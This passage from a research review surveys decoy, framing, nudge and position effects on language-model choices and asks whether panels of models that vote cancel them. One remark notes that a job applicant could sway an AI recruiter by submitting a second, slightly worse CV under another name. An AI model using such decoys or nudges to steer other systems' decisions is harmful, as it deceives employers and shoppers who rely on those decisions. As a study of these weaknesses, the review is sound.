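An experimenter can separate the voting rule's contribution to a context effect from the models' contribution. She runs a Borda count with the decoy present, then deletes the decoy from every ballot and counts again. Any difference between the two counts comes from the rule. If the recount differs from a vote in which the models never saw the decoy, that difference comes from the models, including their random variation.

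Some panels have no explicit rule, because a language model reads the answers and decides. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gave three models two people's ratings of five options and asked for a joint recommendation. One established rule picks the option with the highest total rating, and another picks the option whose lower rating is highest; the two gave different answers in the main test cases. All three models applied the rule perfectly when Du named it. Without a named rule, they still recommended a single option in 93% to 98% of these cases, but they differed in how often their choices matched each rule. A developer who lets a judge model choose the method may not know which of these weaknesses the panel has.

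### Several criteria inside one chooser

Rules for combining rankings may also help explain why a decoy sways a single chooser. In *Reason-based choice*, de Clippel and Eliaz (2012) model a person as two "selves" who bargain with each other. One might care only about price, for instance, and the other only about quality. Each self has a consistent ranking and scores each option by how many of the available options it ranks below that one. The person chooses the option for which the lower of its two scores is highest.

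Take the $1.80 and $2.60 beers from the 1982 experiment. Each beats the other on one attribute, so both have a lower score of 0 and they tie. Then add a beer that costs $1.90 and scored 40:

| Beer | Score on price | Score on taste | Lower score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.80, taste 50 (target) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| $2.60, taste 70 (competitor) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| $1.90, taste 40 (decoy) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

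The target now wins outright. The rule also produces the compromise effect. If the third beer instead costs $1.20 and is rated 30, the $1.80 beer comes second on both attributes, so the lower of its two scores is 1. The other two beers each come last on one attribute, so the lower of their two scores is 0.

Adding the two scores, as a Borda count would, also favours the target when the decoy is present. But it gives all three beers 2 points in the second case, so it produces no compromise effect. De Clippel and Eliaz also consider a version that discards every dominated option before scoring the rest, which removes the attraction effect but keeps the compromise effect. A Borda panel could likewise remove any option that all its members rank below the same rival. In the example with five models, this would remove D and make A the winner again, but D would stay on the ballot if even one model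 preferred it to B.

De Clippel and Eliaz prove that theirs is the only rule of its kind with five properties, one of which is the attraction effect. They therefore describe a procedure that would produce the effects, but do not show whether people use it. The mathematics also applies to two separate people bargaining over a shared choice. Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2022), in *The Attraction and Compromise Effects in Bargaining*, found both effects among people bargaining over known sums of money, although they were harder to observe when one possible agreement paid both sides equally.

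*Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, 2026) models a chooser who pays more attention to some attributes than to others. One of its rules scores each option by its full rank on each attribute, weighted by the attention that attribute receives. Under this rule, a decoy can reverse which of two options is more popular if the target's strong attribute receives more than half as much attention as the competitor's strong attribute, but less than the same amount. With weights of 0.4 and 0.5, the target is chosen with probability 0.217 and the competitor with probability 0.233. Adding the decoy changes these probabilities to 0.183 and 0.158. The remaining probability goes to choosing nothing and to the decoy when it is available. This effect is weaker than the one Huber and colleagues found, because the target's own probability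 falls and regularity still holds.

The other rule gives full credit only to the option ranked first on an attribute and equal credit to all lower-ranked options. With a fixed set of attributes, this rule satisfies regularity and cannot produce the attraction effect. The two rules differ in much the same way as the Borda count, where a decoy can change the result, and plurality voting, where it has no effect.

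Models with several selves can be too flexible to test. De Clippel and Eliaz cite work by Ambrus and Rozen showing that, for a wide class of ways to combine the selves, a model with enough selves has no testable implications. If a language model's choices fit such an account, that would therefore be weak evidence that it weighs attributes in this way.

In de Clippel and Eliaz's model, the decoy matters because each self scores a beer by counting the other beers it beats. If the selves instead rated price and taste on fixed scales, a beer's ratings would not depend on what else the shop sold. Choosing the beer whose lower rating is highest would then produce no decoy effect.

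## Experiments on single models: decoys and added options

Decoys often change a model's own preferences, contrary to the assumption behind the comparison of voting rules. Experiments on single models show that adding an option can change how a model chooses between the existing options, though not always in the direction the 1982 experiment would suggest.

### Decoys among products and job candidates

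Itzhak and colleagues asked models to choose between two frying pans, phones, cars or properties, each with a price and a quality rating, and then added a decoy. The decoy's price was 25% or 50% higher than the target's, its quality was 10 to 20 points lower, or both. They wanted to know how instruction tuning affects these choices. A newly trained language model continues text, and instruction tuning trains it further on examples of requests and good responses. Some developers then add reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people prefer. The table gives each model's context shift in percentage points.

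| Model | Tuning | Target is the expensive product | Target is the cheaper product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (DaVinci) | none | −15 | −17 |
| DaVinci-002 | instructions | −13 | −8 |
| DaVinci-003 | instructions and human feedback | −2 | +8 |
| T5 | none | +2 | −15 |
| Flan-T5 | instructions | −18 | +20 |
| Mistral 7B | none | +3 | −5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | instructions | +24 | −3 |
| GPT-4 | instructions and human feedback | +38 | +5 |

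GPT-4's 38-point shift is about four times the average that Huber and colleagues found among students, but its 5-point shift could be due to chance. GPT-4 sometimes did not choose, so its prompts included a sample question and answer. Tuned models scored higher than their untuned counterparts, except Flan-T5 with expensive targets, but two of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

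GPT-3's negative score reflects its habit of choosing the last option almost every time. Since the experiment used every order, a model that always does this picks the target half the time from two options and a third of the time from three, so it scores −17 points whatever the decoy is. Flan-T5 also scored negatively, but it nearly always chose the expensive product without a decoy, so its score had little room to rise, and it sometimes switched to a decoy that cost even more. Neither model was pushed towards the competitor by the decoy, so models with opposite scores in this table may not offset each other's decoy effects on a panel. Part of the apparent effect of tuning also comes from GPT-3's successors responding more to what the options were.

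Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, tested decoys in hiring by telling GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as fair recruiters for six jobs, including nurse, welder and software developer. For the nursing job, the target applicant had 3 years of experience in clinical decision-making and 6 in patient care, and the competitor had 6 and 3. The decoy had 2 and 5, so it was worse than the target on both counts but had more patient-care experience than the competitor. They told the models that the two kinds of experience mattered equally.

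Averaged over all six orders of the candidates, the decoy made GPT-3.5 more likely to choose the target for every job. It had the same effect on GPT-4 for five jobs, and the effect was larger on average. The exception was mechanical engineer, where the effect appeared once the decoy had the same degree as the target. Valkanova and Yordanov also tried decoys across the range of qualifications. Decoys worse than only the competitor helped the competitor, while decoys worse than both candidates had little influence. This is good evidence that the models responded to the decoy's relation to the other candidates, not just to the presence of a third candidate. GPT-4 also showed signs of the compromise effect, for instance when the third candidate had 1 year of one kind of experience and 8 of the other.

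Results for a single order could be extreme. In one order of the nursing question, GPT-4's probability of choosing the target rose from nearly zero to nearly one.

The decoy's gender also affected GPT-3.5's choices, although it was irrelevant to the job. Valkanova and Yordanov signalled gender only through "his" or "her" in the description. The decoy reliably helped the target only when the two had the same gender, and in two of the six jobs a male decoy made GPT-3.5 less likely to choose the female target. GPT-4 showed no consistent pattern.

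Warning the models about the decoy effect did not significantly change the average shift for either one. The warning included an explanation of the effect, a worked example, and advice to compare candidates in pairs and ignore any candidate who was worse than another on every relevant qualification. With only six jobs, the test could have missed a moderate improvement. For GPT-4, the warning reduced or reversed the effect for house cleaner and social psychologist but slightly increased it for other jobs. Four different descriptions of the recruiter's role also made no significant difference.

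Valkanova and Yordanov point out that an applicant could exploit the effect by submitting a second, slightly worse CV under another name. Old CVs left in a company's database could also trigger the effect by accident.

### Ratings of medical articles

Decoys can affect ratings as well as choices. Liu and He (2024), in *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*, had nine models and 617 people rate the credibility of articles about three COVID-19 treatments on a five-point scale. The target was an article with misinformation, and the decoy was a more blatantly false article on a closely related subject. In the control condition, an ordinary search result replaced the decoy.

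The models went through four searches per topic, and their prompts included the earlier searches and their earlier ratings. The decoy raised GPT-4o's average rating of the misinformation on all three topics, from 3.02 to 3.51, from 2.88 to 3.27, and from 3.29 to 3.62. The human averages barely changed (3.95 to 3.98, 3.68 to 3.62, and 3.96 to 4.01).

Liu and He conclude that models are more susceptible to decoys than people, but the comparison is uneven. Every model received the decoy's full text, while people chose which search results to open, and many never opened the decoy. Among people who opened it before the target, ratings on one topic rose from 3.95 to 4.44, about as much as GPT-4o's largest rise. The other two topics showed no clear effect.

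The direction also varied among models. The decoy lowered GPT-4o mini's rating of the misinformation on one topic from 4.04 to 3.53, and it lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on another from 2.75 to 2.28. (Several published rows for two older Claude models are identical to rows for Llama 3 70B, so the results for those models are best set aside.)

When Liu and He gave the models each search separately, without the history, the effects mostly shrank. GPT-4o's rating rose significantly on only one topic. The decoy lowered GPT-3.5's ratings on all three topics, by between 0.4 and 0.7 points, although it had raised them on all three, significantly on two, when the history was included. A context shift can therefore change sign within a single model when the rest of the prompt changes.

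### Later models

Most of these models are now several generations old, and researchers have run fewer decoy experiments on newer ones. In *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025) tested several GPT models for four effects: similarity, attraction, compromise and repulsion. Repulsion is the opposite of attraction: an inferior option near the target makes the target less popular. They found all four, although the decoy placements that produced each effect differed somewhat from those in people. Context also affected the models' written suggestions and lists of pros and cons. Decoys also work on models that operate websites through a graphical interface, according to *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), which cites a 2025 study by Bösch on product choices.

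The broadest recent evidence comes from Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. They had twelve models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba, choose between investments described by expected return and risk. The models were good at rejecting investments that were worse on both measures, but adding such an investment still changed how strongly they preferred one of the other two. The order of preference was mostly stable, so the change showed mainly when a model was nearly indifferent between those two.

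Their account of how a model chooses helps to explain this pattern. Before it writes a word, a language model gives each candidate word a numerical score, called a logit. If the model must answer with a single letter, the probability of option i is

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(uⱼ/τ)

where uᵢ is the score of that option's letter, the sum runs over the model's whole vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. Dividing the probability of A by that of B removes the sum, which leaves

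ln[P(A)/P(B)] = (u_A − u_B)/τ

The left-hand side is the log-odds between the two options. If the scores of A and B did not depend on the other options, adding an option would not change these odds, and menu independence would hold exactly. It fails because the model computes every score from a prompt that includes the added option.

Researchers often measure shifts in log-odds in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A shift of 1 nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives an illustrative example using a survey question about how important family is. Removing the answer "not at all important", which the model hardly ever picks, cuts the probability of "very important" from 84% to 75% and raises that of "not very important" from 7% to 15%. The odds of "very important" over "not very important" fall from 12:1 to 5:1, a shift of about 0.9 nats.

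The effect of a given shift in nats depends on the model's starting probability. A shift of 0.5 nats towards A raises the probability of choosing A over B from 50% to 62%, but if that probability starts at 95%, it rises only to 97%.

### Added labels in the Jev study

*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) measured these odds directly in a much larger experiment. It made 299,463 calls to Jev, an online service that takes a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option, without writing any text of its own. The main tasks were to identify what a customer wanted from a message, using 77 labels for banking requests in one dataset and 150 more general labels in another. Rajput and colleagues registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data, which left less room to choose a favourable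 analysis afterwards.

For each message, the experiment compared the correct label, A, with B, the wrong label that Jev had rated most plausible in a preliminary run. It then added a third label, C, and measured how much the log-odds between A and B changed. The analysis used 647 messages, some from a third dataset of news articles, on which A and B had each received at least 5% of the probability. Each comparison averaged the results from listing A before B and B before A.

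Jev's answers vary slightly between identical calls, so some of the measured shift would be noise. To correct for this, Rajput and colleagues repeated every measurement. Suppose the true shift is s, and the measurements with two and three options have noise variances v₂ and v₃. The expected square of the measured shift is then s² + v₂ + v₃. The difference between two repeats of the same measurement contains that measurement's noise twice, so its expected square is 2v₂ for two options and 2v₃ for three. Subtracting half the sum of these two squared differences from the square of the measured shift gives an estimate of s². The square root of the average estimate gives a typical size for the shift, regardless of direction.

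| Added label | Typical shift in the two main datasets, in nats | Average shift towards the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated subject | 0.20 to 0.23 | +0.05 |
| Random label from the same dataset | 0.20 to 0.21 | +0.03 |
| Similar to the correct label A | 0.26 to 0.31 | +0.01 |
| Similar to the wrong label B | 0.24 to 0.32 | +0.10 |
| Paraphrase of the wrong label B | 0.43 to 0.52 | +0.36 |

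Noise in the same comparisons was 0.15 to 0.17 nats, and every typical shift was statistically significant after removing it. If A and B started at even odds, a shift of 0.20 nats would make the split 55 to 45, and a shift of 0.52 nats would make it 63 to 37. The unrelated label moved the odds between A and B even though it received at most 0.1% of the probability.

The two columns differ because most of the shifts went in different directions on different messages and largely cancelled out in the average. A label similar to B typically moved the odds by 0.24 to 0.32 nats, but the average movement was only 0.10. A test using only averages would have missed most of the menu dependence.

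On average, adding a label similar to B took probability mainly from B and so moved the odds towards A, which is the similarity effect. The data ruled out the attraction effect for these labels, since it would have made B more popular. But the added labels were not decoys in the classic sense, because labels for banking requests have no attributes, such as price or taste, on which one could be worse than another. Rajput and colleagues leave true decoys and a test of regularity for future work, so their result is not evidence that Jev would be unaffected by a decoy among beers or job applicants.

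The paraphrase of B plays the same role as the second Beethoven recording. Menu independence predicts that adding it would cut A's average probability from 0.656 to about 0.49. Elimination by aspects, a theory by the psychologist Amos Tversky, predicts that the paraphrase would take half of B's share and leave A's unchanged. In the experiment, Jev treated the paraphrase as a substitute for B, but not an equal one. A's average probability was 0.640, and the paraphrase received only about a third of the combined probability of the two versions of B.

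Adding one label had a modest practical effect. Jev's top choice changed on 15% of all the banking messages, including those with a clear answer, when the added label was a paraphrase, and on 5% to 6% when it was not. When Rajput and colleagues repeated an identical call, the top choice changed on about 1%.

### Scoring options separately

Jev can also answer yes/no questions, so Rajput and colleagues could test one of the remedies suggested by voting theory. They asked separately whether each label fitted the message and compared the probabilities of "yes". Adding labels now had almost no effect. The ratio between the probabilities for A and B typically moved by no more than 0.02 nats, even with 128 options. Jev answered the questions independently even when they were all in the same call.

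However, choosing the label with the highest probability of "yes" was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than letting Jev choose from the list. With 128 options, accuracy was 69%, compared with 85% with the list. Ties explained little of the gap. It may exist partly because a list helps the model tell similar labels apart. For example, "card not working" may seem to fit a message until "card swallowed by machine" appears beside it.

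This drawback may be avoidable. Rajput and colleagues also tested Kev-4B, a model that scores every option separately by design and then scales the scores to add up to 1. Adding a label changed its odds between A and B by only 0.01 to 0.03 nats. With two options, it was right on 74.7% of the hard messages, slightly more than Jev's 72.9%. But with 255 options, most of them unrelated to the message, its accuracy fell to 57.8%, while Jev's fell to 62.7%. Each irrelevant label received a small share of the probability, and these shares added up.

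A third system, an ordinary language model (Qwen3.5-4B-Base) that read all the options in its prompt, was more menu-dependent and less accurate. One added label typically moved its odds by 0.70 to 1.10 nats, and it was right on only 54.9% of the hard messages with two options. Menu dependence is therefore not necessary for accuracy or a sign of it. These comparisons were exploratory, and the three systems differ in many ways besides how they read the options.

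Asking for separate evaluations also helped in an experiment without a decoy. In *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 70B chose repeatedly between pairs of options, with a full record of past payoffs in the prompt. Both models tended to favour options that had done well relative to their past alternatives, even when other options had paid more. Emphasising the comparisons made the bias worse, but it disappeared when the prompt first asked the models to estimate each option's expected payoff. Unlike the warning to recruiters, this instruction gave the models a specific calculation to do.

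### Long menus

Adding many options can shift the odds much more than adding one. Rajput and colleagues increased the number of options from 2 to 255 and found that the shift in Jev's odds grew steadily each time the number of options doubled.

| Options | Typical shift, labels from the same dataset | Typical shift, unrelated labels | Accuracy with unrelated labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.26 nats | 0.26 nats | 85.2% |
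| 32 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 84.7% |
| 255 | 0.80 | 1.02 | 81.4% |

Where the dataset had too few labels, unrelated ones filled the remaining places. These distorted the odds more than relevant labels did, and at 255 options they had also moved the odds against the correct label by 0.31 nats on average. A shift of about 1 nat could turn a probability of 0.70 into anything from 0.46 to 0.86, so a developer should not compare probabilities that Jev computed from lists of different lengths.

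Longer lists had the opposite effect on Laya, an open model with the same kind of interface. *Rigel-Ladon* (Khan, Tiwari and R, 2026) tested it on lists of up to 35 options, with each longer list containing all the shorter ones. Each doubling of the list raised the log-odds of the correct label over a fixed rival by 0.24 to 2.07 nats.

Laya's overall accuracy still fell, because a longer list contains more rivals. In most of the tests, accuracy a with K options followed the formula

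ln[a/(1 − a)] = b − c ln(K − 1)

where b depends on how well the model does with two options. If menu independence held and all the wrong labels were equally tempting, c would be 1, because ten rivals would cut the odds of a correct answer to a tenth of their value with one rival. Khan and colleagues estimated c at 0.68 to 0.88. For a model that is right 95% of the time with two options, a value of 0.8 implies an accuracy of 75% with eleven options, against 66% under menu independence. The formula was off by 5 to 11 points for the longest lists in a pool of 35 labels drawn from five different tasks. All the texts were also synthetic, and the results cover only one family of models.

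General-purpose language models also do worse when they have many options to choose from. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, tested models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Phi families on tasks such as medical diagnosis, with 5 to 160 options and one correct answer. Accuracy fell on every task as the number of options grew. Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy but did not stop the decline. Adding irrelevant text instead of options did not reproduce the decline, so prompt length cannot be the whole explanation.

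Lin and colleagues also found that the score of the correct answer fell relative to that of the strongest wrong answer. This does not necessarily contradict the results for Laya, because the two measurements differ. Khan and colleagues followed the same competing option throughout, whereas the strongest wrong answer among 160 is usually stronger than the strongest among five. The gap Lin and colleagues measured could therefore shrink even if no added option changed the odds between any two others. Their results show that long menus are hard for models, but they are weaker evidence of a context effect than the experiments on Jev and Laya.

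Lin and colleagues found two changes to the procedure that helped. One divided the options into small groups and had the model choose among the groups' winners, and the other combined the model's answers from several shuffled lists. With 160 options, each change raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the two tasks where they tried it. Both use a single model several times, so a developer can get some of the benefits of a panel without adding a second model.

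### Which way the shift goes

In these experiments, added options changed the choices of many models, but not always in the same direction. An inferior applicant made the applicant it resembled more likely to be chosen, while a label similar to Jev's wrong answer made that answer less likely to be chosen. One likely reason is that years of experience make it obvious that one applicant is better than another, whereas the same evidence in a message can support either of two similar labels. The difference between the tasks cannot be the only reason, because long lists of labels shifted Jev's and Laya's choices in opposite directions.

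A developer therefore cannot assume that a panel's members share a decoy effect or that their effects will cancel. The 38-point shift in GPT-4's choices of expensive products is weak evidence of how GPT-4 would sort banking messages, and even weaker evidence of how another company's model would.

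## Experiments across models: whether wording, position and nudges push them the same way

Averaging cancels a context effect only if models shift in opposite directions. These directions are easier to compare for wording, sales messages and screen position than for decoys, because researchers have tried the same changes on many models at once.

### Cues about the shopper

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had twelve models choose between standard and premium versions of 100 products, such as a $29.99 fishing reel with a graphite body and a $69.99 reel with an aluminium body. A sentence before the question gave either a pleasure-oriented or a practical cue about the shopper. For example, the shopper either had just earned a small reward and saw the purchase as a treat, or was making an ordinary purchase with no reason for a treat. The experiment used five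 types of cue and about 140,000 questions, most of which varied the premium product's price or quality.

All twelve models, from small open ones to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, chose the premium product more often with the pleasure-oriented cues, and the average model was more than twice as likely to choose it. The treat cue had the largest effect, raising premium choices by 248% compared with its practical counterpart. Paying with a gift card instead of from a checking account had the smallest effect, raising them by 36%.

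Some of these shifts are reasonable. A shopper who wants a replacement "without overpaying" is giving information about her budget that a good assistant should use. The gift card is a cleaner test because the shopper keeps any unspent money either way, so its effect may be the best evidence of bias, even though it is the smallest of the five.

Larger models were not reliably less sensitive to the cues. The two largest Qwen 3 models were less sensitive than the two smaller ones, but the largest Gemma 3 model was roughly three times as sensitive as the smallest. Letting the four Qwen 3 models reason before answering did not reduce the effect and significantly increased it for two of them. Across models, the cues mattered most on questions where a model had a weak preference under a neutral prompt. Majority voting can enlarge a shift that the models share on such questions.

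Sun and colleagues also pooled data from several models, but for a different purpose. They wanted to know whether the cues changed how much weight the models gave to price and quality. For the ten models whose answer probabilities they could see, they fitted the regression

D = β₁H + β₂ log r + β₃H log r + controls

D is the log-odds of the premium product over the standard one, and H is 1 for a pleasure-oriented cue and 0 for a practical one. In one set of regressions, r is the factor by which the premium product's price was raised, and in another it is the ratio of the two products' quality scores. β₃ therefore measures how much the cue changes a model's response to price or quality. A theory of human choice predicts that pleasure-oriented cues make people less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality.

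Only 26% of the combinations of model and cue fitted both predictions. When Sun and colleagues pooled the models for each type of cue, only one of the five types fitted both. This pooled analysis describes how the models weigh price and quality on average, and did not combine their answers to each question into one choice, as a vote would. Since every model moved towards the premium product, the average of their choice shares must have moved that way too. The result of a vote depends on the individual questions, but anyone could calculate it from the responses that Sun and colleagues released.

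### Two wordings of the same game

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, found a larger shared shift. In their scenario, every living person chooses A or B. Those who choose A always survive, and those who choose B die if fewer than half of all people choose B. One wording describes individual consequences: choosing A guarantees survival, and choosing B may mean death. The other describes group consequences: if most people choose A, those who chose B die, and if most choose B, everyone survives.

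Wang and Zhang gave each wording 20 times to 82 models from 11 families, and the models did not communicate with each other. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the individual wording and 68.8% with the group wording.

All 11 model families chose B more often with the second wording than with the first, but the size of the shift varied widely. Mistral's models went from never choosing B to always choosing it. DeepSeek's went only from 25% to 35%, a difference that could be due to chance, and Gemini's from 0% to 38%. Most of the other families ended between 68% and 85%. Claude's models ended at 71% and gave no valid answer in the remaining trials. Whenever they gave a valid answer, they chose A with the first wording and B with the second.

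Suppose each family had one vote and cast it for the option its models chose more often. The panel would choose A by 11 votes to 0 with the individual wording and B by 9 votes to 2 with the group wording. Adding more families would not prevent this reversal unless they were much less sensitive to the wording than these.

This is only one pair of prompts, and the group wording is less explicit. It only implies that those who choose A always survive, so some models may have misunderstood the rules. Wang and Zhang also suggest that isolation makes models more sensitive to wording, but they did not test this against a group of models that could communicate.

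### Nudges in online shops

A nudge is a design feature that steers a choice without removing any options. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested nudges on 17 models shopping in a simulated online store. Each model had two similar products open in separate browser tabs and had to put one in its cart. In some trials, one page included a line describing the product as, for instance, a best seller or the top pick of Wirecutter, a review site.

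Nudges moved 16 of the 17 models towards the nudged product, by an average of 15 percentage points across all the models. When the two products had the same rating and price, the average effect rose to 32 points, and 15 of the 17 models still moved that way. The exceptions were Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose small shift in the other direction was not statistically significant, and GPT-4.1 Nano, which did not move. A panel that averaged all 17 models' choice shares would therefore have kept the full 32-point shift. (Thirty people who chose between the original products moved by about 10 points.)

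Some of these nudges are relevant information. An expert's recommendation can be a good reason to buy something, especially when the products otherwise look the same. If a user doesn't want the model to rely on such recommendations, an instruction seems to work well. When Cherep and colleagues told six of the models that the user did not trust experts, the effect of the expert recommendations almost disappeared.

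Badges on a results page also pushed models in the same direction. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned badges to products on pages of eight and showed the pages to Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For a product that a model would otherwise choose 10% of the time, an "Overall Pick" badge raised the probability to 24% for Claude, 20% for GPT-4.1 and 43% for Gemini. A "Sponsored" badge lowered it to between 8% and 9% for all three.

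Preselected options had an even stronger effect on Jev, the service that returns probabilities without writing text, and on two similar systems, Microsoft's Decision-1 and Liquid AI's d1. In *Nudging Decision Models* (Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues, 2026), each system bought one of two products in each of six grocery categories. Without a nudge, the systems bought the target product 47% to 49% of the time.

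| Nudge towards the target | Decision-1 | Jev | d1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop had already selected it | 97.5% | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| A label said it had the highest customer satisfaction | 75% | 82% | 96% |

Each product in a pair was the target in half of the runs, so a system that always bought the same product would score 50% without a nudge, just as an indifferent system would. The figures without a nudge therefore do not show that the systems were indifferent. The preselected option must have overridden whatever preferences they had in nearly every case, possibly because keeping it required no action, whereas choosing the other product took an extra click.

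Reasoning may change which nudge works best without protecting a model from nudges. Kaltenpoth and colleagues cite an earlier version of the experiment, in which Halimeh and colleagues tested six language models. With more reasoning, the models kept 86% of preselected products, down from 92%, but 98% of purchases followed the satisfaction label, up from 96%.

### Position on the page

Models differ most in how position affects their choices. Allouah and colleagues arranged eight products in two rows of four and shuffled them to separate the effect of position from the appeal of each product. Their estimates imply the following choices if all eight products were identical.

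| | Top row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% | 15% | 35% | 30% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 51% | 17% | 16% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 22% | 14% | 34% | 29% |
| Average of the three | 70% | 29% | 22% | 27% | 22% |
| No position bias | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Averaging removes most of the column bias. GPT-4.1 chooses from the first column half the time, but the average rate across the three models is 29%, close to the 25% expected without bias. The preference for the top row remains because all three models share it.

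This cancellation may not last. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row, but the official release favoured the top. A panel that used the preview version to offset the other two models' bias would have stopped working that way when Google updated the model. Telling the models to ignore position did not substantially reduce the bias, which also appeared when the models received the products as a plain ranked list without images.

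### Order when the options are similar

Cherep and colleagues found opposite order effects among their 17 models. With the store's products unaltered, GPT-4.1 Nano was 89 percentage points more likely to choose a product when it viewed that product first, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was 35 points less likely. Most of this disagreement disappeared when the products were more alike.

| Products compared | Models favouring the first product viewed | Models favouring the second | Average effect of being viewed first | Average without GPT-4.1 Nano |
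|---|---|---|---|---|
| As sold | 9 | 8 | +4.7 points | −0.5 points |
| Same rating | 1 | 16 | −11.4 points | −17.9 points |
| Same rating and price | 2 | 15 | −19.3 points | −26.3 points |

These counts include effects too small to distinguish from chance, including most of those in the first row. Even so, the order effects cancelled when ratings gave the models a reason to prefer one product, and mostly pointed the same way when the models had little other basis for choosing. A panel therefore protects least against order effects when the choice is close. GPT-4.1 Nano offsets some of the shared bias, but only because it nearly always picks whichever product comes first.

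Order effects also depend on how good the options are. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, asked three models to choose between job applicants and between paint colours for a child's room. All three tended to favour the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor, but they switched at different levels of quality. For pairs of colours, they favoured these positions:

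| Quality of the two colours | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | first | first | first |
| Second highest | first | second | first |
| Second lowest | second | second | first |
| Lowest | second | second | second |

Pooling these models could therefore cancel some of the order effect for colours of middling quality, but not for the best or worst ones. The comparison is approximate because the models did not all choose between the same colours. With three options, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku sometimes favoured the middle one. Llama 3 8B did not, and it never chose the middle option when the colours were of the second-highest quality.

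A developer can also deal with order effects in a single model by counterbalancing, which means asking the question in every order and combining the answers. This prevents the order from favouring either option, but it can hide a preference. Suppose a model values option A at 5 and option B at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. It will always pick the first option, so the two orders produce a tie even though the model prefers B.

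Yin and colleagues suggest asking many times at a higher temperature, so that the answers vary. In this example, if the noise raises or lowers the first option's value by up to 0.4, the model picks B 87.5% of the time when B comes first and 37.5% of the time when A does. Overall, B wins 62.5% of the time. In the experiment on colours, this method found a significant preference in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and quality level, although the models had almost always chosen by position at a temperature of zero.

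### Panels of stronger models

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that whether better models have fewer biases for a panel to cancel depends on the type of question. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, a January working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, they gave twelve models 16 questions that psychologists had used to study people, 6 about preferences and 10 about beliefs.

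One preference question has two parts. In the first, a person receives $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, the person receives $2,000 and chooses between a certain loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. The final amounts are the same in both parts, but most people take the certain option in the first and gamble in the second. The belief questions ask for judgments such as probability estimates.

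Larger and more recent models gave more human-like answers to preference questions and more rational answers to belief questions. Claude 2 gave mainly human-like answers to one of the six preference questions, while Claude 3 Opus did so for four. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten belief questions correctly, while the later Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten. Telling the models to think as rational investors helped modestly with both types of question.

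If this pattern holds, strong models leave little for pooling to correct on belief questions, and pooling may not correct much on preference questions because the models increasingly share people's biases. But the best models in the study did not fully agree. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B gave mainly human-like answers to only three of the six preference questions, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so for five. These models are also several generations old. Sun and colleagues tested newer models and found no consistent relationship between a model's size and its sensitivity to cues, so a panel of today's strongest models is not necessarily more biased than a panel of weaker ones.

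### Which effects are likely to cancel

None of these experiments compared a panel's decisions with those of its members, so the last column of the table is an inference from the direction each model's decisions shifted.

| Context | Direction across models | Likely result of averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure-oriented or practical cue | all 12 the same way | survives |
| Individual or group wording | all 11 families the same way | survives |
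| Endorsement or preselected option | nearly all towards the marked product | survives |
| Top or bottom row | 3 of 3 towards the top | survives |
| Column on the page | differs by model | mostly cancels |
| Viewing order, products as sold | evenly split | mostly cancels |
| Viewing order, matched products | mostly towards the second | survives in part |

Models may respond similarly to cues, endorsements and wording because they learn what these mean from much the same text. A word such as "treat" suggests spending more, whichever company trained the model. A column's position on a page has no such meaning, so a model's preference for one column may depend on training details that differ between companies.

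Even when a cue pushes several models in the same direction, a majority vote might remove its effect, because the models may not shift on the same questions. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) found that, in a test with job offers, language models switched abruptly from one job to the other as the wage gap changed, while people's choices changed gradually. A weak cue might then affect a model only when the wage gap is close to the point where that model switches. If the models switch at different points, the cue would sway only a few of them on any one question, and the others could outvote them. A vote could not remove the effect of the wording in the survival game this way, because the wording changed the usual answer of 9 of the 11 families on the same question.

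Averaging across models is most likely to cancel position effects, which a developer can also remove from a single model by shuffling the options. Wording effects are harder to remove because there is no complete set of wordings to average over. Weighting the two versions of the survival game equally would put support for B at about 37%, but a third version could change that figure considerably.

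## Measurements of how often models make the same mistakes, and why

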